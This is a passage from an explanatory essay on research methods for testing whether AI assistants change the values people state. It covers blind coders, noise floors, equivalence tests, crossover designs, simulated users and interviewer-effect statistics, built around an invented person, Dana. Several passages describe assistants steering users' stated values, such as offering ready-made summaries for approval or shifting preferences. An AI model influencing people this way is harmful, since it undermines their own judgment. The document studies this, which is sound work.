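Someone other than the two helpers should judge whether two of Dana's cards express the same value. A helper that had told Dana "the life you two have built is at the heart of this" might well interpret her answer to fit that remark. Su and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to favor text from their own model family. Because GPT-5 had made the predictions and DeepSeek models had done the interviews, they had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the transcripts.

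Klingefjord and colleagues' process is weaker in this respect. Before participants see the card from their own interview, a prompted language model looks for an existing card that might express the same value. If it finds one, the participant sees that card instead and says how well it fits. Later, 95 percent said their merged card represented them well. But asking people to approve a ready-made card resembles what the second assistant did with Dana, and it could create the agreement the tester wants to measure.

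The coder also shouldn't know which helper Dana talked to. Su and colleagues ran an audit in two ways that suggests how much such knowledge can matter. When the auditor had the person's choice and GPT-5's prediction, it found relevant evidence in the transcript for 63 percent of a sample of correct predictions and 15 percent of wrong ones. When it had neither, the figures work out to about 53 and 51 percent. Hindsight may not explain the whole gap, because the first audit used a stricter standard of evidence for wrong predictions. Still, a coder who knows that only one assistant offered summaries could easily find the difference they expect.

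Removing the assistant's name may not be enough, since its vocabulary can reveal which one it is. The tester can check by asking coders to guess which assistant was used. If they do better than chance, they weren't blind. Using two coders also helps, because their agreement shows how clear the rule is. In the blind audit, a second model agreed with the first about whether relevant evidence existed in 81 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance.

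### How often people disagree with themselves

Even a perfect coder would find that some people's answers change when the helper stays the same. The noise floor is how much a person's stated values vary when the same helper simply asks the same questions again. It includes variation in the assistant, which may word its questions differently each time, as well as variation in the person. (Splitting the two requires a larger design with several helpers and repeats.)

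In a small study reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies to questions they had asked, then compared the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better". With 75 comparisons, the true overall rate could be from about 57 to 78 percent, and the range is probably wider because the comparisons came from only ten people.

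Choosing between chatbot replies matters much less than deciding what to do about a job and a partner, so we can't use these numbers as Dana's noise floor. But if she started out leaning 55 to 45, her case is more like the slight preferences than the strong ones.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person made 60 comparisons per session over three to five sessions. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison, and they did so more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

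Someone who departs from their usual answer 20 percent of the time is less consistent than that may sound. If each answer is independent of the last, any two of their answers will differ 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), which happens to match the rate of disagreement in the study of chatbot replies. The true rate in the general population may be higher, because the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions were probably more careful than average.

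Keswani and colleagues regard only some of this as noise. Someone may weigh the patients differently after more thought, and an AI that learns from people should follow that change but ignore one caused by tiredness or wandering attention. To look for lasting changes, they fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Agreement between the models from two sessions fell as the gap between the sessions grew, which suggests that some people's way of deciding shifted. If people's answers had only scattered around a fixed way of deciding, agreement should not have depended on the gap.

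For some participants, the later models relied on fewer features of the patients. These participants may have worked out what mattered, or they may have been bored after a hundred or more similar questions. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on choices alone are poor at showing how and why people change their preferences.

In a helper-independence test, the repeat conversation with the same helper therefore has to come after the same delay as the conversation with a different helper. Otherwise, changes from two weeks of reflection could be mistaken for an effect of the new helper. The repeat also has to use the same version of the original helper, which testers can't always arrange. Su and colleagues had to switch interviewers between two waves of participants because DeepSeek-R1 was no longer available.

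The questions should stay the same too. Su and colleagues' dilemmas included five pairs of questions that posed the same trade-off in different forms, such as a choice and a rating. Participants took the same position on both questions in only 32.6 percent of pairs, compared with the roughly 29 percent expected if they had answered at random.

The two questions in each pair differed, so this wasn't a repeat test, and some of the inconsistency may come from how the researchers matched the options. But the result shows how a poor measure can make helpers look interchangeable. If Dana's answers on such a measure already agree little more often than chance, changing the assistant can hardly make them agree less. GPT-5's predictions from the complete transcripts were consistent on 48.3 percent of the same pairs, so a model that writes up people's values may also make those values look steadier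 than they are.

### When a difference counts

Some disagreement between helpers is to be expected, and it counts as a helper effect only if it exceeds the noise floor. The tester needs two figures, both from comparing each person's first answer with their second:

excess disagreement = (share of people whose answers differ with another helper) − (share whose answers differ with the same helper)

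This measure tracks changes within individuals, so it can detect people moving in opposite directions, which the group averages in the three-assistant experiment could not.

To claim that the helpers lead to the same values, the tester needs an equivalence test. An excess that isn't statistically significant is not enough, because a small study can miss a large effect. Before seeing any data, the tester chooses a margin, which is the largest excess that would be too small to matter. The tester must then show that the data rule out anything larger. The right margin depends on how people will use the answers. An assistant that will filter Dana's job openings for years should have to meet a stricter margin than one that helps her think for an evening.

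Suppose 400 people with decisions like Dana's talk to assistant A. Two weeks later, a randomly chosen half talk to A again and the other half talk to assistant B. A blind coder compares each person's two cards. The tester has set the margin at 10 percentage points.

| Conversations | People whose cards differ | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A again | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| A, then B | 72 of 200 | 36% |

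Someone who saw only the second row might announce that changing the assistant changes what 36 percent of people say they value. But about 30 percent would have given a different answer anyway, so the excess is 6 points. Its standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 200) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points.

The 90 percent confidence interval is 6 ± 1.645 × 4.7, which runs from −1.7 to 13.7 points. Equivalence tests conventionally use 90 percent, which allows a 5 percent chance of error at each end. The interval includes zero, so the tester can't claim a helper effect. It also extends past 10, so they can't claim equivalence either, which means the study was too small to answer the question.

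With 2,000 people in each half and the same percentages, the interval would run from 3.6 to 8.4 points. The tester could then say that changing the assistant has an effect, but one within the margin. If changing the assistant had no effect, the tester would need about 360 people in each half for an 80 percent chance of demonstrating equivalence.

Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before they see the results, because the choice of margin can determine the conclusion. In Su and colleagues' study, 26 participants also answered four fixed follow-up questions, which were the same for everyone. GPT-5 predicted these people's choices with 40.2 percent accuracy when the transcript included the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4 percent when it included the fixed ones instead. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.8 to +4.2 points, so the result would pass an equivalence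 test with a margin of 5 points but fail one with a margin of 3.

Even a pass here would be weak evidence that people reached the same values, because neither kind of transcript predicted choices reliably better than knowing nothing about the person. Two transcripts that don't help predict choices will look equivalent however different the conversations were. To check for this, a tester could add a third assistant instructed to push people in one direction. If the measure can't detect that assistant's influence, finding no difference between A and B is very weak evidence that they affect people in the same way.

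## How can we learn what someone would have said with a different helper?

The tester wants to know what the same person would have stated if a different helper had led the first conversation. In the invented study of 400 people, everyone talked to an assistant twice, but the second conversation doesn't reproduce the conditions of the first. By then people have had two more weeks to think and have already written down an answer.

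Write V_i(h) for what person i would state with helper h. This is the V(p, h) used above, with the person in a subscript so that we can average over people. V_i(0) is the unaided baseline, and its meaning depends on what the person does in place of the conversation. The effect on person i of replacing helper A with helper B is

V_i(B) − V_i(A)

Statisticians call these two answers potential outcomes, and we can observe only one of them at a time. Estimating the missing answer is called counterfactual elicitation. The tester can base the estimate on other people's answers, Dana's own answer at another time, the helpers' replies to the same words, or the answers of a simulated Dana.

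### Other people's answers

If chance decides who talks to which helper, the people who get A and the people who get B are alike on average. Each group can then stand in for what the other would have said:

average of (V_i(B) − V_i(A)) = average of V_i(B) − average of V_i(A)

We never observe the difference on the left for any one person, but each group gives us one of the averages on the right. The experiment with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini worked this way.

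Random assignment gives only the average effect, which can hide opposite changes in individuals. Suppose V_i is the personal-focus score, and replacing A with B raises it by 0.4 for half the people and lowers it by 0.4 for the other half. The average effect is

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0

So the experiment finds nothing, although the change of assistant affected everyone.

The spread of the scores might reveal these opposite movements. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, personal-focus scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 at the start. If that is the spread with A, and B's effect has a standard deviation of 0.4 and is unrelated to people's scores with A, the standard deviation with B would be √(0.84² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.93. A tester would need roughly 750 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. If B raises low scores and lowers high ones, the spread may not grow at all.

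It is better to record beforehand which way people are leaning and compare the averages separately for those leaning towards the job and those leaning towards staying. This works only if the tester has guessed which characteristic matters.

The groups also have to stay comparable until the end of the study. If people who dislike open questions quit assistant A but would have finished with B, the remaining groups will differ even if neither assistant affected anyone's values.

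### The same person with several helpers

In a crossover, each person talks to several helpers in turn, and the order varies from person to person. With two helpers, A and B, half the people talk to A first and half talk to B first.

Varying the order in which people use the assistants separates the assistants' effect from changes over time. Suppose B raises a person's score by e compared with A, and everyone's score also rises by t between sessions, regardless of assistant. Scores then change by t + e for people who go from A to B, and by t − e for people who go from B to A. Half the difference between these changes is e, because t cancels. The tester also needs fewer participants, because comparing people with themselves removes the stable differences between them.

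*ComplLLM* (2026) describes a study of this kind, in which 232 people evaluated written conversations under four conditions that differed in what extra signal, if any, appeared next to the text. Each person evaluated seven randomly chosen conversations per condition, with the order of conditions drawn at random from all 24 possible orders. Four orders (ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB) would have been enough to balance the design, because across them every condition appears once in each position and directly follows every other condition exactly once. This is called a Williams design, and Rahman and colleagues used one to rotate their dilemmas and questionnaires.

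Dana has only one job offer and will remember what she wrote about it, whereas someone who evaluates a series of strangers' conversations has little reason to repeat an earlier answer. Suppose that memory of the first answer makes people move only half as far in the second session as the new assistant would otherwise have taken them. If e is 0.4, people who go from A to B change by t + 0.2 and people who go from B to A change by t − 0.2, so the tester estimates e as 0.2. If everyone repeated their first answer, the two assistants would look identical. Balancing the order doesn't help, because memory shrinks the difference in both orders.

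There are reasons to expect some of this. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that people who tailor a message to an audience later remember and judge the message's subject in line with what they wrote, and that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behavior. Dana may also want to appear consistent to whoever reads both answers.

A washout period is a gap between sessions meant to let the first helper's influence fade. The right length is hard to determine because the neutral assistants' influence mostly faded within a session, while changes in moral judgments lasted for two weeks. The tester can check whether the influence has faded by measuring people's values again just before the second conversation. But Dana could forget the assistant's emphasis and still remember her own sentence. A long gap also brings real changes, and the firm won't keep the job open indefinitely.

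Parallel question forms, which are sets of different questions that measure the same thing, make it harder for people to copy an earlier answer. Rahman and colleagues used three such sets of portraits. In their pretest, scores on each set correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with scores on the full questionnaire. But the average scores for two of the four value groups differed by up to 0.37 points between sets, which is about the size of the shifts they later measured. A tester who always used one set after helper A and another after helper B could mistake that difference for an effect of the helper, so testers need to rotate the forms as well as the helpers.

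The first sessions of a crossover are also a randomized experiment, and participants have no memory of another helper to distort the results. If the gap between A and B is 0.4 in the first sessions but 0.2 in the whole crossover, memory or carryover is the likely explanation. Checking this takes more people, which reduces the crossover's advantage of needing fewer participants.

### The same words sent to several helpers

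In a forked conversation, Dana writes her opening message only once, and the tester sends it to several assistants and compares their replies. Coders could record which considerations each assistant raises, how much it writes about the salary and about her partner, and its first question. The tester should send the message to each assistant several times, because replies from the same model also vary.

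Models can respond very differently to the same text. *C-VARC* (2025), which presents a large collection of Chinese value rules, reports that at least two models chose differently in 7,191 of 10,998 dilemmas, or 65.4 percent. In one dilemma, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo put parental authority first, while GPT-4o and the Llama models put the child's preferences first. The 65.4 percent figure overstates how often any two models would disagree, because a dilemma counts even if only one of the many models chose differently from the rest. The models also had to pick an option, while an assistant helping someone think things over doesn't.

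What an assistant emphasizes is more relevant to Dana. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) reports exploratory results for four models, including an index of how much their replies engaged with other people in the situation, for example by naming them and citing their circumstances. In English, Anthropic's Sonnet averaged 265 on this index and Meta's Llama averaged 72. In Japanese, the figures were 286 and 10. If these differences carried over to Dana's decision, one assistant might discuss her partner at length while another hardly mentioned him. The tester would also have to hold constant the language she writes in.

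But a forked conversation measures differences in what the person receives, and these needn't produce different values. In the experiment with three assistants, everyone's conversation began with the same message, so the first replies were much like a fork. The median first reply was 191 words long from Claude, 151 from ChatGPT and 87 from Gemini. Yet the three groups' values moved by similar amounts, and Rahman and colleagues found that the number of words a person received didn't predict how far their values moved. Nearly identical replies could also lead to different values. If the only difference between two replies was a question about the last time Dana turned down a job, that question might change her mind.

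The tester can't continue the conversations with the other assistants past their first replies, because Dana hasn't answered them. The tester could give B her real conversation with A up to her fifth message and ask for the next reply. That shows how B would reply at that point, but Dana's five messages are partly answers to A's questions, and with B she might have written about something else by then.

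Forking costs almost nothing and is most useful for choosing which helpers to test on people. If two assistants' replies differ no more than repeated replies from one of them, there is little point in recruiting hundreds of participants to compare them.

### A simulated person

We could run a computer model of Dana with each helper, resetting it before each conversation. That would seem to give us both V_i(A) and V_i(B), without memory of one conversation affecting another.

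Before today's chatbots, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to recommender systems, which choose what content to show people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, they tried to predict, before a recommender was deployed, how it would change its users' preferences. They trained a model on records of what an existing recommender showed users and what those users chose, so that it could estimate a user's preferences at each moment. To test a new recommender, they let it offer a list of items, had the model predict what the user would pick, added that pick to the user's history, and repeated the process.

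Preferences also change without a recommender, so Carroll and colleagues needed something like V_i(0). They used a recommender that showed items at random and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". They chose this as an approximation because nobody can observe users who can access all content and take it all in.

The model predicted the average drift under the random recommender quite well without any data from that recommender. But the users in this experiment were simulated too, because Carroll and colleagues needed to know the true preferences to check their estimates. They acknowledge that the method might not work as well on real people, whose preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world.

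Simulated users today are usually language models given a description of someone to act out. Some developers train them on records of real conversations. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, criticize labeling each conversation after it has ended and then training the simulator to act out the label. A user labeled "easily frustrated" may have been frustrated by the old assistant's poor answers, and the simulated user will be frustrated with a good assistant too.

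In their example, customers buy one item 80 percent of the time when an assistant recommends it, and another item 20 percent of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of all conversations ended in a purchase. A new assistant always recommends the first item, so 80 percent of its conversations should end in a purchase. But a simulator that first draws the label "bought" or "didn't buy" at the old rate, and then acts it out, still produces a purchase only 50 percent of the time.

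One of their remedies is to describe only what was fixed before the conversation began. A description of Dana could say that she turned down a job abroad four years ago, but not that money comes second for her, because she may have concluded that only with the old assistant's help.

Even a careful description omits most facts about Dana, and the language model fills the gaps using whatever else it has read, including the helper's side of the conversation. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, so the model may play a serious athlete. The other keeps to generalities, so the model may play someone less active. If the two simulated men then report different levels of satisfaction, the cause may be the differences between the men rather than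 the quality of the coaching.

In the simplest version of Dana's case, she is either ambitious or settled. Suppose ambitious people put a weight of 0.8 on their career and settled people 0.2, and no assistant can change this. Assistant A asks about career plans, and the model plays an ambitious Dana in 70 percent of runs. Assistant B asks about home, and the model plays an ambitious Dana in 30 percent. The averages are

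with A: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

with B: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

The tester measures a helper effect of 0.24 when the true effect is zero. With real people, both assistants would have the same shares of ambitious and settled Danas, because people's histories are fixed before anyone assigns them a helper.

Lin and colleagues propose to detect this by asking simulated users about things the conversation couldn't have changed, which statisticians call negative controls. In one experiment, they specified only the age and sex of 100 simulated users. Each user talked to an assistant told to be positive about a particular book and, separately, to one told to be negative about it. Afterwards, the researchers asked the users about their race, citizenship and politics, and whether they had heard of the book before the conversation. Their answers often varied with the assistant's slant, and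 the size of this effect differed a lot between models.

Adding details to the description reduced the drift in many cases, but the choice of details mattered. In a related survey experiment, specifying region, income, education and marital status at first made the drift worse for several models, while answers to questions about the topic itself helped. For Dana, that would mean describing her past choices between work and home before her income. Even if the model gave the same answers about her race and citizenship each time, it could still vary her ambition, so those answers wouldn't prove that it was playing the same Dana.

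A tester might try to solve this by telling the model that Dana has no settled view. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested statements of this kind. They changed one trait in a description, such as whether the user likes risk, and checked whether an unrelated choice, such as the color of a phone case, changed too. They counted an item as drifting if the probability of choosing an option changed by more than 15 percentage points on average.

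When the description gave a definite color preference, at most 1 of 320 comparisons crossed the drift threshold for each of the five models. When it said that the user had no preference, 51 to 81 percent of the 160 items drifted, depending on the model. Ren and colleagues call this the "neutrality gap". In a second set of 477 constructed decisions, 0 to 3.6 percent drifted with a stated preference and 37.7 to 76.3 percent with stated neutrality. Longer life stories didn't eliminate the gap.

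The models generally interpreted the instruction correctly. In 515 of 800 combinations of a model and an item, the model reported the user's neutrality correctly at least 90 percent of the time, but the unrelated trait still affected its choice. So we can't check whether a simulated Dana behaves as if she is undecided by asking her whether she is.

This experiment varied the description, not the helper, so it doesn't show that an assistant's remarks would have the same effect. They probably could, since the model reads both the description and the remarks before choosing. This weakness is serious for our purpose because a helper is most likely to influence the stated values of people who are undecided.

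The answers of a simulated Dana may also depend on how the tester asks. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a short description of a user's preferences and asked for money values in two ways. Suppose a model estimates that Dana would pay at most $2,000 a month for one apartment and $2,300 for another, and the rents are $1,900 and $2,100. The first apartment is then worth $100 a month more to her than its rent, and the second $200 more. If the tester asks directly how much the second rent would have to change to make her indifferent between the two, a consistent answer is an increase of $100.

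Ford and colleagues ran 48 such comparisons per model on flights, apartments and hotels, and collected 15 answers to each question. The two methods' results differed by more than chance would explain in 41.7 to 87.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2.1 to 12.5 percent, the two methods clearly gave opposite preferences between the offers. No model's answers fit a single consistent set of money values across all the tests.

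People reverse themselves in a similar way, as the casino bets showed, so inconsistency alone doesn't make a simulation unfaithful. Ford and colleagues say the useful comparison would be with people answering the same questions, but they had no human data. A tester who uses simulated people should at least ask the same questions after every helper. Otherwise, the effect of a different question could be mistaken for an effect of the helper.

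Because of these problems, a simulated Dana can't yet replace real participants, but it is good for rehearsing a study and finding faulty instructions before participants see them.

### A protocol for Dana's decision

The designs work better together than alone. Suppose a tester recruits 900 people who, like Dana, have a job offer in another city and a partner who would rather stay. Assistants A and B run on the same model, but A asks only open questions, while B also offers summaries for the person to approve. The tester prepares four parallel sets of choice cases and rotates them across the four measurements below.

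1. Before anyone has an assistant, each person fills in a values card alone, answers one set of cases, and writes the message they would open a conversation with. Neither assistant can have influenced that message.
2. The tester sends a sample of these messages to A and B ten times each. If the replies differ no more between the assistants than within each, the tester revises the instructions before going on.
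3. Chance divides people into five groups of 180. The groups talk to A twice, B twice, A then B, or B then A, or write alone twice for as long as a typical conversation takes.
4. Right after the first session, everyone fills in a new card and answers another set of cases.
5. Two weeks later, they answer a third set before doing anything else. Rahman and colleagues recommend delayed measurements like this one, because answers given straight after a conversation may reflect what it made prominent. It also shows whether the washout was long enough.
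6. The second session starts from the same opening message, and nobody sees their earlier cards. Everyone then fills in a last card and answers the fourth set.
7. Blind coders decide whether the cards from the two sessions express the same value.

The tester first compares the 360 people who started with A with the 360 who started with B, to measure the average helper effect without carryover. Comparing both groups with the people who wrote alone can reveal a shift common to both. The tester then measures the excess disagreement among people who changed assistants, compared with those who kept theirs. This comparison has 360 people on each side, the number the earlier calculation required for a margin of 10 points. Because memory makes all the cards more alike, the true excess may be larger than measured.

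Suppose the first-session averages for A and B are almost equal, but the cards differ for 30 percent of the people who kept their assistant and 45 percent of those who changed. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from about 9 to 21. Then the assistants lead some people to different values, but these effects cancel out in the averages.

If Dana was in the group that went from A to B and her two cards differ, she still can't be very confident that the switch caused the difference. Assuming that switching assistants only adds to the changes that would have happened anyway, about 30 of every 45 people whose cards differed after the switch would have given two different cards even if they had talked to the same assistant twice.

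## What does using several helpers add?

If Dana's two cards differ, the cause could be the assistant, the time in between or chance. More conversations would help to show which, provided they vary in the right ways. Ensemble elicitation means using several helpers, and if possible several prompting styles and occasions, then working out how much of the variation in people's answers comes from each.

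Survey researchers faced this problem long before there were AI assistants, because human interviewers also affect the answers they collect.

### One interviewer, many respondents

In 1946 the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis described a method called interpenetrating samples, in which the researcher randomly divides the people in a survey into groups and gives each group a different interviewer. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the interviewers are responsible. Rahman and colleagues did much the same with their three assistants. Records of everyday use are a poor substitute, because people pick their own assistants, and those who pick Claude may already differ from those who pick ChatGPT.

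Ackermann-Piek, Schröder and colleagues (2019), in *Interviewer Effects in Standardized Surveys*, distinguish interviewer variance from interviewer bias. Variance arises when interviewers influence answers differently. Bias, the survey researcher's term for a shared shift, arises when they all push answers in the same direction, as when students overstate their grades to any interviewer. Most of the research is about variance, because studying bias usually requires a true value to compare the answers with. A university can look up a student's grades, but there is no such record of Dana's real priorities.

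The usual measure of interviewer variance is the intra-interviewer correlation, written ρ:

ρ = (variance between interviewers) / (variance between interviewers + variance among people with the same interviewer)

If ρ is 0.01, one percent of the variation in answers comes from who asked the questions. An interviewer's typical push is then a tenth of a standard deviation (√0.01), which nobody would notice in a single interview. But everyone who talks to that interviewer gets the same push, so it doesn't cancel out when the researcher averages their answers. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the variance of the average, compared with giving each person a separate interviewer. If each interviewer talks to m people,

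design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) reports values of ρ from 0.001 to above 0.20, with medians typically below 0.02. Even at 0.02, an interviewer who talks to 50 people produces a design effect of 1.98, which widens the margin of error by about 40 percent. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues therefore advise at most 10 to 50 interviews per interviewer, depending on training and experience.

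Questions about values may well be more prone to interviewer effects than the median question. Stefkovics and Ligeti, in *What types of survey questions are prone to interviewer effects?*, compared 31,270 of these correlations from the European Social Survey and found that attitude questions and other non-factual questions were especially susceptible. The interviewers were human and met people face to face, so the numbers may not apply to chats with an AI.

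An AI model can interview everybody. AAPOR's *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, suggests treating each distinct model configuration as an interviewer and measuring ρ in the same way. Suppose one assistant talks to 10,000 people and ρ is 0.01, which is an illustrative value. Then

design effect = 1 + 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 101

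effective sample = 10,000 / 101 ≈ 99

So the average of 10,000 answers is as uncertain as the average of 99 people who each talked to a different assistant. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because with one assistant the effective sample can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 100. Adding assistants helps a great deal:

| Assistants | People per assistant | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
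| 1 | 10,000 | 101 | 99 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 34 | 291 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 11 | 910 |
| 200 | 50 | 1.5 | 6,711 |

When the result is read as what people value regardless of who asks them, the standard formula gives a margin of error about ten times too small. The researcher with one assistant can't detect this from the data, because answers collected by a single assistant can't be used to estimate ρ. If the researcher only wants to know what people tell this particular assistant, all 10,000 answers count in full.

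The experiment with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gives a rough estimate of ρ for assistants with identical instructions. The three groups' averages differed no more than would be expected by chance with groups of 50, so the best estimate is zero. But three assistants are too few to rule out a ρ of 0.05, and at that value one assistant's effective sample size could never exceed 20.

### Splitting up one person's answers

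The design effect concerns the average of many people, but Dana wants to know about herself. For that we need generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s for tests in which several things can affect a score. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, ask how well someone can infer a "universe score" from a few observations. For Dana, this would be her average over all the helpers and occasions that the tester accepts as reasonable.

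Suppose each conversation ends with a score for how much weight the person puts on their career. The score is a sum:

score = overall average + person + helper + person-by-helper + residual

The tester estimates how much each part varies. These variances are invented for illustration:

| Source | Variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.50 | Some people put more weight on their careers than others, whichever helper they talk to |
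| Helper | 0.01 | Some helpers get higher scores from everybody |
| Person-by-helper | 0.15 | A helper raises some people's scores and lowers other people's |
| Residual | 0.33 | The same person's score changes when the same helper asks again |

The residual is the noise floor expressed as a variance. The person-by-helper part is the kind of helper effect that group averages miss. The tester can separate the two only if some people talk to the same helper more than once. Otherwise, the two are combined in a single figure of 0.48.

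If everyone talks to the same n helpers once each, the relative coefficient is

0.50 / (0.50 + (0.15 + 0.33) / n)

The coefficient is 0.50 / 0.98 ≈ 0.51 with one helper and 0.50 / 0.66 ≈ 0.76 with three. It is roughly the correlation we would expect between the two sets of results if everyone repeated the whole process with new helpers. At 0.51, someone who looked more career-minded than most with the first helper could easily look average with the next. The coefficient is called relative because it concerns how people compare with one another.

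Talking to one helper three times is less useful. That divides the residual by three but leaves the person-by-helper part whole:

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.15 + 0.33 / 3) ≈ 0.66

Even an unlimited number of conversations with one helper would reach only 0.50 / 0.65 ≈ 0.77, about the same as one conversation with each of three helpers. Dana could talk to her usual assistant every evening for a month and get a very steady answer that still depended on which assistant she used.

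A G study (for generalizability) estimates the variances, and a D study (for decision) uses them to predict how other designs would perform. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) applies this approach to audits of the brands that language models recommend, to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both. With the invented numbers above, a tester who is limited to three conversations per person should use a different helper for each.

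The helper's own variance, 0.01, doesn't appear in the relative coefficient at all. If everyone talks to the same helpers and one of them adds 0.1 to every score, the order of people stays the same. It does matter if the tester wants to know the level of someone's score, for example whether Dana is above some cutoff. The corresponding coefficient, called the index of dependability, counts helper variance as error too:

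0.50 / (0.50 + 0.01 + 0.15 + 0.33) ≈ 0.51

The result is hardly any lower. But a helper variance of 0.01 out of a total of 0.99 gives a ρ of about 0.01, the value that made 10,000 people as informative as 99. The same helper variance can therefore barely affect how well we tell people apart but make estimates of what a population values much less precise.

In everyday life, people don't all use the same helper. If Dana uses A and her partner uses B, the helper variance also affects the comparison of their stated values.

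Neither coefficient can detect a shift that all the helpers share. Suppose Dana would score −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 with three helpers, but all three push everyone 0.4 points towards their careers, so she scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The gaps between her own scores, and between her scores and everybody else's, don't change. Variances depend only on these gaps, so every figure in the table stays the same, and the relative coefficient with three helpers is still 0.76. The 0.4 is added to the overall average, where it looks like a fact about people. Adding more helpers with the same push wouldn't reveal the shift, which is about as large as the one Rahman and colleagues found.

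### Model, prompting style and occasion

So far a "helper" has been one thing, but an AI helper is a model plus its instructions, and the tester may want to know which of them matters. In generalizability theory each thing that could vary is a facet. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, works through a design in which several raters score people's essays on several prompts, which gives seven sources of variation. If we replace raters with models and essay prompts with prompting styles, these are:

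- the person, the model and the style, each on its own
- person-by-model, such as Dana scoring higher with Claude while others score lower
- person-by-style, such as Dana changing her answer when the summaries stop, whichever model she is using
- model-by-style, when a style affects everyone's answers with one model but not with another
- the three-way combination, which can't be separated from leftover error unless people repeat conversations

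Treating the occasion as a facet too brings the total to 15, so few testers could estimate everything well. But they shouldn't assume that the combinations are negligible. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) developed instructions for a GPT-4o interviewer that asked people in Germany about migration. When they tried the same instructions with the newer GPT-5, the interviewer lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long. They went back to GPT-4o for the main study. A tester who had replaced only the model might have blamed GPT-5 for a problem that came from combining it with those instructions.

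AAPOR's criteria for AI in surveys distinguish sensitivity, which is whether results change with a different model or slightly different instructions, from reliability, which is whether they change when the same system runs again under the same conditions. Results can be reliable but still sensitive to the choice of helper, in which case the person-by-helper variance would be large and the residual small.

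The questions can also be a facet, perhaps a bigger one than the helper. *Generalizability theory and example* reports a real assessment in which the variance between persons was 0.298 and the person-by-task variance was 0.493. How well someone did compared with other people depended more on which task they got than on any lasting difference between them. If values behave like this, we would learn little about Dana from her answers to a single dilemma, whoever helped her, and adding helpers would not make up for the lack of other dilemmas.

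### Several helpers or several readers

A much easier kind of ensemble uses language models only as readers. The tester records Dana's conversation with one assistant, gives the transcript to five models, and asks each of them what she values. Because these models never talk to her, their agreement can show how clear the transcript is, but not whether another helper would have led her to say something else. If the assistant wrote that "the life you two have built is at the heart of this" and Dana agreed, all five models will find that in the transcript.

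Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, tested an ensemble of readers on 12 two-hour interviews that human interviewers had conducted in China about people's hopes and anxieties. Six experts read each transcript in English and chose which of Schwartz's ten basic values it expressed, and a majority vote determined the top three. Four open models did the same task with four different prompts, reading each transcript either whole or in segments.

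Identifying the values in a text is hard even for experts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.39 with one another. The two most consistent models, Qwen and Llama, scored 0.55 and 0.54 for agreement between their own answers under different prompts, and DeepSeek scored 0.13. A model that made the same mistakes under every prompt would score 1, so a high score doesn't show that a model is accurate.

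On average, Qwen picked 57 percent of the experts' top three values, close to the 58 percent for a single expert compared with the other experts. Llama picked 52 percent and Mistral 50 percent. DeepSeek picked 25 percent, less than the 30 percent expected from choosing three of the ten values at random.

Kostina and colleagues then combined the models in groups of three and took a majority vote. These ensembles scored roughly 55.5 percent, slightly below Qwen alone. That was 9.5 percentage points higher than the average single model, but DeepSeek pulls that average down to about 46 percent. The ensembles did rank the values better than Qwen. Voting seems most useful when the tester doesn't know beforehand which model is best.

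Readers can have a shared shift, just as helpers can, and voting can't fix an error that all the readers make. All four models assigned the value "Security" much more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues allow that the models may have noticed something the experts overlooked, which is hard to dismiss when the experts agree so little with each other. But the models could just as easily share a bias, in which case adding a fifth model with the same bias would only make the result look more reliable.

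To compare the two kinds of ensemble, suppose that 0.10 of the residual variance of 0.33 comes from how the reader interprets the transcript. Averaging over an unlimited number of readers would remove this part, and the relative coefficient with one helper would rise from 0.51 to

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.15 + 0.23) ≈ 0.57

Three helpers with one reader each gave 0.76. Readers are still worth having, because they cost almost nothing and the tester needs the cards coded anyway. But a study that reports "five models agreed on what this person values" may have used only one helper, in which case it hasn't tested whether the values depend on the helper.

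### Which helpers, and how many

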